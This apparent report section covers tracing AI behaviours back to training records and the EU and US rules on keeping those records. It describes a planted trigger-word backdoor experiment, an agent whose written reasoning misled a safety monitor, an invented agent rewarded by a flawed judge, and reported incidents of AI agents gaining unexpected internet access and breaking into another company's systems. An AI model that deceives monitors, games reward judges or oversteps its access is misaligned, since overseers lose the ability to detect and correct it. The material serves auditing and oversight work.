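*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution methods on a planted behaviour with a known cause. A language model with 1.5 billion weights learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It first saw ten examples, and then, early in reinforcement learning, some of the outputs containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus. An attribution method should be able to find the outputs that earned the bonus among all the others.

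The methods found the training steps that changed the weights, but within those steps they were no better than chance at identifying the outputs that had earned the bonus. Overall, when they picked as many outputs as had earned the bonus, about 40% of the picks were right, compared with 9% for random picks. Ranking outputs by the size of their gradient, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well as the methods did. Nautiyal then scored outputs individually. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, one checkpoint gave 0.624 with one set of fresh outputs and 0.526 with another, so a developer who ran the analysis once could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

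In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the suspected outputs, those that had earned the bonus, reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other outputs at random had no effect in any of them.

Nautiyal also ran into two of the record-keeping problems that affect audits. The training logs contained hashes instead of text, so the individual scores had to come from newly generated outputs rather than the ones the model had learned from. One run had silently resumed an interrupted attempt and mixed the records of both, which only a check of the starting state and the number of outputs revealed.

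### Searching an archive with language models

A language model can label a million trajectories, which is too many for people to read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases of unexpected internet access. A first scan looked for simple signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

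An earlier, less thorough search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. It covered about 141,000 but missed a set that included one of the four incidents. The company noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Even a very good model can't find anything in transcripts that an earlier step left out.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces 345,667 published trajectories to 27,803 to compare the habits of different models. It discards trajectories from intermediate checkpoints and those with fewer than five steps. These filters make sense for comparing finished models, but someone tracing a habit through a training run needs the intermediate checkpoints most of all, and the very short episodes may include crashes.

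Long trajectories also have to be split up. The system in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) labels them in chunks, carrying a memo from one chunk to the next, and keeps its labels in a versioned codebook with a log of revisions. Investigators need the codebook's version for the same reason they need the judge's.

The text being labelled can also mislead the model that labels it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too. An investigator should therefore run the search both with and without the agent's reasoning.

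The usual way to measure labelling errors is to compare a sample of the labels with human judgements. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label flawed reasoning, then checked 100 random episodes by hand and found that 93 of the labels matched. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could be from about 86% to 97%.

Overall agreement also reveals little about rare behaviours. Suppose that agents climb the shelves in 1% of a million episodes, and that the labelling model catches 90% of these cases but also flags 2% of the normal episodes. It then flags 9,000 real cases and 19,800 false ones. Over two-thirds of the flags are wrong, although the model labels nearly 98% of all episodes correctly. If people have measured both error rates, the true rate is

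p = (m − b) / (a − b),

where m is the share of episodes flagged, a is the share of real cases caught and b is the share of normal episodes flagged. Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%.

To measure a, people have to find cases that the model missed, which takes a lot of work. In this example, about 1 in 970 unflagged episodes is a missed case, so a reviewer would have to watch about 2,900 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A quicker check is to add known cases to the archive and count how many the search finds, although known cases may be easier to recognise than unknown ones.

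All of this takes more compute with video. At two frames a second, the invented run has 240 million frames to label. If the labelling model reads each frame as 250 tokens, that is 60 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as the prompts, tasks and event texts would need at 100 tokens per episode. To reduce this, software can quickly search the action log for patterns of key presses and pass only the matching episodes to a video model.

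### An investigation in the invented run

Suppose the finished agent often walks up to a valve in a real warehouse, stops beside it and leaves it open. The reward report lists one possible cause, which is that judge-2 was known to pass agents that stood beside the valve. Other possible causes are the new world model at update 520 and the faulty filter that removed dark worlds until update 600. The procedure below was developed for this report from the investigations above, and its results are invented.

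1. Measure. The team defines the behaviour as spending the last five seconds next to the target without operating it. It runs all 20 saved checkpoints on the 2,000 comparison prompts, using wm-3.3 for every one so that the worlds don't change. At one accelerator-hour per hour of video, this costs about $5,200. The rate is 2% at checkpoint 50, 9% at checkpoint 500, 18% at checkpoint 700 and 12% at the end. The rise began long before update 520, so neither the new world model nor the filter can have started it. The fall began after judge-3 took over at update 700.
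2. Split by source. Software searches the action log for episodes without any movement keys in the last 120 frames and finds 90,000. A video model watches the last ten seconds of each, 250 hours of video instead of 33,333, and people check samples of its labels. Valve tasks turn out to make up 10% of the training episodes but 55% of the cases, so the behaviour is 11 times as common there as in other tasks.
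3. Compare rewards. Among valve episodes that failed, the team compares judge-2's scores for agents that stopped beside the valve with its scores for the others. The averages are 57 and 30. With a batch average of 51, stopping beside the valve had a positive advantage, so training reinforced it. The gap favoured stopping in 660 of the 700 updates under judge-2 (94%), but in only 155 of the 300 under judge-3 (52%).
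4. Inspect. People watch 50 random videos from each group and read the judge's instructions. Judge-2's rubric awards up to 50 points for reaching the target, which is also the success threshold.
5. Retrain. The team starts again from checkpoint 500 and trains to update 700 in three versions. One is unchanged, one leaves out the episodes where the agent stopped beside its target, and one leaves out the same number of random episodes from each update.

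The comparison in step 3 must be made within each update, because an agent's rewards and habits both change over time. Suppose stopping has no effect on the judge's score, and the average score is 30 early in the run and 50 late. If 1% of the early episodes and 15% of the late ones end in a stop, the stopping episodes average 48.75 and the others 39.2. Pooling the whole run would show a gap of more than nine points in favour of a behaviour that the judge never rewarded. Matching by task matters for the same reason, but it is harder in generated worlds because each prompt may occur only once. OpenAI had several outputs for the same problem, whereas the team has to compare similar tasks.

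Only step 5 tests a cause directly, and it is expensive. Generating the worlds for 200 updates costs about $26,000. Nautiyal found the planted word in 100%, 40% and 70% of test replies after three runs with identical settings, so one run per version is not enough. Three runs of each version would cost about $235,000, nearly twice as much as generating the original run's video. Stopping after 50 updates would reduce this to about $59,000, but the difference between the versions would probably be smaller.

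The team could instead replay the logged batches, which takes less compute than generating new ones. *D'BEAST* (2026) does this for self-driving agents. Because it replays a fixed log exactly, it can remove a whole update or only the penalty within it. The team could similarly keep every episode and replace only judge-2's scores with judge-3's, which would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the worlds. But the retention scheme deletes most exact frames after 14 days, so the team would have to do this soon after training or use lossy video.

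Replaying the log without certain episodes can also give a different result from a new run without them. The logged episodes from update 600 come from a policy that had already learned to stop beside valves, and they stay in the log even if the team removes the episodes that taught it to stop. In a new run, the changed policy would produce different episodes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes two "what if" questions that have the same answer for a fixed dataset but can have different answers when the learner shapes its own future data.

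If the rate at update 700 is 18% in the unchanged version, 18% without the random episodes and 10% without the suspected ones, then the suspected episodes caused most of the increase after update 500. Their effect doesn't account for the 9% rate already present at checkpoint 500. In one of Nautiyal's three retraining tests, the model still produced the planted word on about 65% of the test prompts after the removal, because it had already learned the word from the ten examples before reinforcement learning.

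If the rate stays at 18% in all three versions, the suspicion may be wrong, or the cause may be spread too thinly to remove. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study in which sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was so widespread in the training data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data. In that case, a version trained on judge-3's scores from the start would be a better test, because it changes the reward for every episode.

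## What laws and outside auditors can ask to see

OpenAI and Anthropic used their own staff and records to trace the causes of their models' odd behavior. An accident investigator or hired auditor would have to ask for such records, and as of late November 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States seems to require developers to keep them. European rules require descriptions of training, and Illinois will require audits of safety procedures. But a developer could probably delete every episode of the invented run on its last day without breaking any of these rules, as long as it could still describe the run in general terms.

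### European rules for systems in use

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and to monitor the system's operation and its performance after sale. For some biometric systems, they must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. These events all occur after training. If the warehouse agent counted as high-risk, Article 12 would cover what it did in the real building during the power cut, but not how often it had trained in the dark.

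The article applies from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Under Article 19, the logs must be kept for at least six months.

Some engineers interpret Article 12 more broadly. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers, links it to tracing faults back to the training data and to using a unique run identifier to reconstruct how a model was produced. This is good practice, but Article 12 doesn't mention training. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Of these, only the model version can be traced back to training, and only if the developer still has a lineage graph.

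Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, including datasheets that describe the training methods and the provenance and main characteristics of the training data. The description can be general.

### European rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models. A small policy that only operates valves is probably not one, but an agent built on a large language model may be, and so may a world model that turns any text into video. Providers must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI, give a shorter version (Annex XII) to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content.

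The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for technical documentation. The form covers the stages of training, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and the models and methods used to generate any synthetic data. For the invented run, a thorough answer would name wm-3.2 and wm-3.3, describe the judge and the blank-frame check, and report the number of frames (2.9 billion). The form has no entry for environments, prompts or reward code. The invented run has a million episodes, and the recommended lengths of the form's entries on training and data total 2,000 words.

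The AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, receives the form only on request. Companies that build on the model learn how the provider filtered its data but not how it obtained the data. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can also request other information it needs for its tasks. For example, it could ask which worlds the faulty check rejected after update 520, but the developer could answer only if it had kept the log.

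The public summary includes more about reinforcement learning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Its section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", with AI feedback in reinforcement learning as an example. Judge-2 clearly fits, and the frames from wm-3.2 probably do too, since the policy learns from them. An environment program like those of OMNI-EPIC is harder to classify, because a language model wrote the code but the agent learns from what happens when the simulator runs it. The provider could report it under "other sources", which also covers human feedback.

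If the model that generated the data is on the market, the provider names it and links to that model's summary. For an unreleased model, a general description is enough. A reader could learn which world model generated the warehouses, but not what the prompts were or what the judge rewarded.

The figures are similarly coarse. The run's 33,333 hours of video fall in the range of 10,000 to 1 million hours, as would the video from a run 25 times as long. Providers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and that term could well cover experience that an agent gathers during training. Providers must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

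The AI Office has been able to enforce the summary since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Where they no longer have the information, they may leave gaps if they state and justify them.

### American laws and the Illinois audit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, concerned a state register of AI auditors, but a register does not require developers to hire an auditor.

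Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

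The developer largely determines whether the auditor would see training logs. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the act, above all whether it follows its own published safety framework. If the developer promises in that framework to log every training environment, the auditor needs to see the log, but if the framework doesn't mention environments, the auditor has little ground to ask for one. A cautious company may promise less because the state can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeatedly breaking its own framework.

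The act mentions reinforcement learning only in its definition of a frontier model, which is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and other later training. The invented run's 50,000 accelerator-hours, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, come to 1.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/550 of the threshold. The act would cover the warehouse agent only if its developer had built it on a much larger model. It is unclear whether computing used to generate worlds counts as reinforcement learning, which could matter for a developer close to the threshold.

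The only agreement at the federal level is voluntary: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control: technical monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. This may involve training records, but it does not oblige the company to keep any.

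### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders more access than the law requires. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access."

Anthropic's plan would let evaluators observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). The first evaluator was Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, which already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. In October, Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access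 to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). That access should in principle include training records, though the reports do not list which ones.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the evaluation, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks on site to review alignment tests.

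Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has the terms closest to an audit of training. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people will spend four months at OpenAI and that one of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. They will receive results from reinforcement learning runs "with available reasoning traces and rewards" and can query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The terms cover only available records, so Apollo cannot examine what OpenAI did not store. OpenAI may also withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

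Critics consider this a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that it falls short of the pledge.

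Von Arx's point about messages also applies to generated environments. In the invented run, the episode log shows that the blank-frame check rejected dark worlds, but only a message or changelog entry would show whether anyone knew it was doing so.

### Conflicts over the records

Trade secrets cause the most open dispute. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks say the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks to rivals. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. One person told Reuters that the material companies consider most valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.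 For example, a rival could copy a judge's rubric, but an auditor can find the valve flaw only by reading it. Separate commitments to each field of a record let a company withhold prompts that an auditor doesn't need, but the auditor still has to see the rubric.

Personal data enters generated environments when developers build them from real use, as the Qwen Team did with its assistant sessions. A user's name left in one of those sessions could appear in hundreds of environments and in the logs of every agent trained in them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can often have their data erased, but not if another law requires the company to keep it. No law requires episode logs, so a developer who keeps them can't use that exception.

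The developer can use the lineage graph to find every prompt, video and exported example that came from the deleted session, then erase the text and its nonce. The commitment stays in the hash tree so that the other records still verify, but nobody can open it any more. It is uncertain whether a data protection authority would accept the remaining hash, and the erasure does not change the trained weights.

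Copyright is less settled. A world model may draw a well-known game character because a prompt describes something similar. The stored video could then be an infringing copy, and publishing the log would distribute it. The Commission's template does little to help rightsholders with this, because it requires no list of individual works and the AI Office does not check work by work. In the United States, a video without a human author probably has no copyright. Secrecy is then the main way to stop rivals from copying it, which gives the developer another reason not to disclose it.

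Retention periods rarely match. The Code's ten years apply to a form of a few pages, and the Illinois period applies to the auditor's report. The evidence behind both can be deleted much earlier. The retention scheme for the invented run keeps no video beyond five years, so an auditor in year eight would have the episode logs, the world model and a description. A developer who has promised to delete user data after 30 days could not keep prompts containing that data any longer.

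### Four forms of access

| Form of access | Where it exists | What it would show about the invented run | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | EU public summary, state transparency reports | that a world model generated the training video | the judge's flaw and the faulty filter |
| Sample that the auditor chooses | a term that a contract could include | whether the planned mix of worlds reached training | rare events, and gaps in periods not sampled |
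| On-site reading | Illinois from 2028, OpenAI's pilots | why the team changed the filter or the judge | anything outside the agreed scope |
| Proof without disclosure | research prototypes | that the log is unaltered and the updates follow from it | whether a prompt or rubric was sensible |

Summaries can contain very little information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquired data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The company had named only broad sources, such as public internet pages, partners and users.

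A small sample can be very informative if the auditor chooses it and the developer has already committed to the log. For example, an auditor could watch 300 random episodes from updates 521 to 600 in ten hours. About 24 would be dark worlds instead of the planned 60 (20%), a gap far too large to be chance. If the auditor instead drew 300 episodes from the whole run, about 57 would be dark, because the 80 faulty updates lower the overall share only from 20% to 19%. Random variation alone is about 7 either way, so the auditor would not notice the fault. The auditor can use the changelog to choose which periods to sample.

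An auditor who reads records on site can follow a suspicion from a video to the filter's code and then to the engineer who wrote it. But if the terms of access forbid copying, the auditor will have trouble proving later what a record contained. Published roots partly solve this problem if the auditor's report cites episode numbers.

Cryptographic proofs protect a developer's secrets better than other kinds of evidence, but auditors learn the least from them. A developer could prove that 20% of the committed records have the label "dark" without revealing any prompts, but the proof would not show whether those labels are correct. Neither the Illinois act nor the EU forms mention such proofs.

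### The case for requiring full logs, and the case against

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest argument for access to records from the whole of development. It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, wants traceable data supply chains and machine-readable documentation for datasets, including information about the people who labelled the data. Neither organisation asks for a log of every generated episode, but their arguments require at least that the records exist when someone has a reason to inspect them.

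The companies' main argument against disclosure is the risk of leaks, which justifies limiting who reads the logs but not deleting them. In its notice, the Commission instead defends a simple narrative summary as a balance between transparency and trade secrets that also spares providers, especially small ones, unnecessary work. For generated environments the burden is smaller than it sounds, since the retention scheme costs about $27,000 over five years, and a startup that trains in text would pay much less.

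Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that access alone achieves much. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up. Six people watching video eight hours each workday for four months would indeed see only about 3,800 of the invented run's 33,333 hours. But his objection applies mainly to reviewing everything. Ten hours of well-chosen video were enough to find the missing dark worlds, and the auditor could choose them only because the log covered the whole run.

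Detailed logs can also be used against the company that keeps them. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". In American lawsuits each side can demand relevant records from the other, so a company with complete logs can be made to hand over more evidence than a rival that routinely deletes its own. As long as logging is voluntary, only careful developers face this disadvantage. A legal duty to log would remove it and would also give European developers the exception to erasure requests that they now lack.
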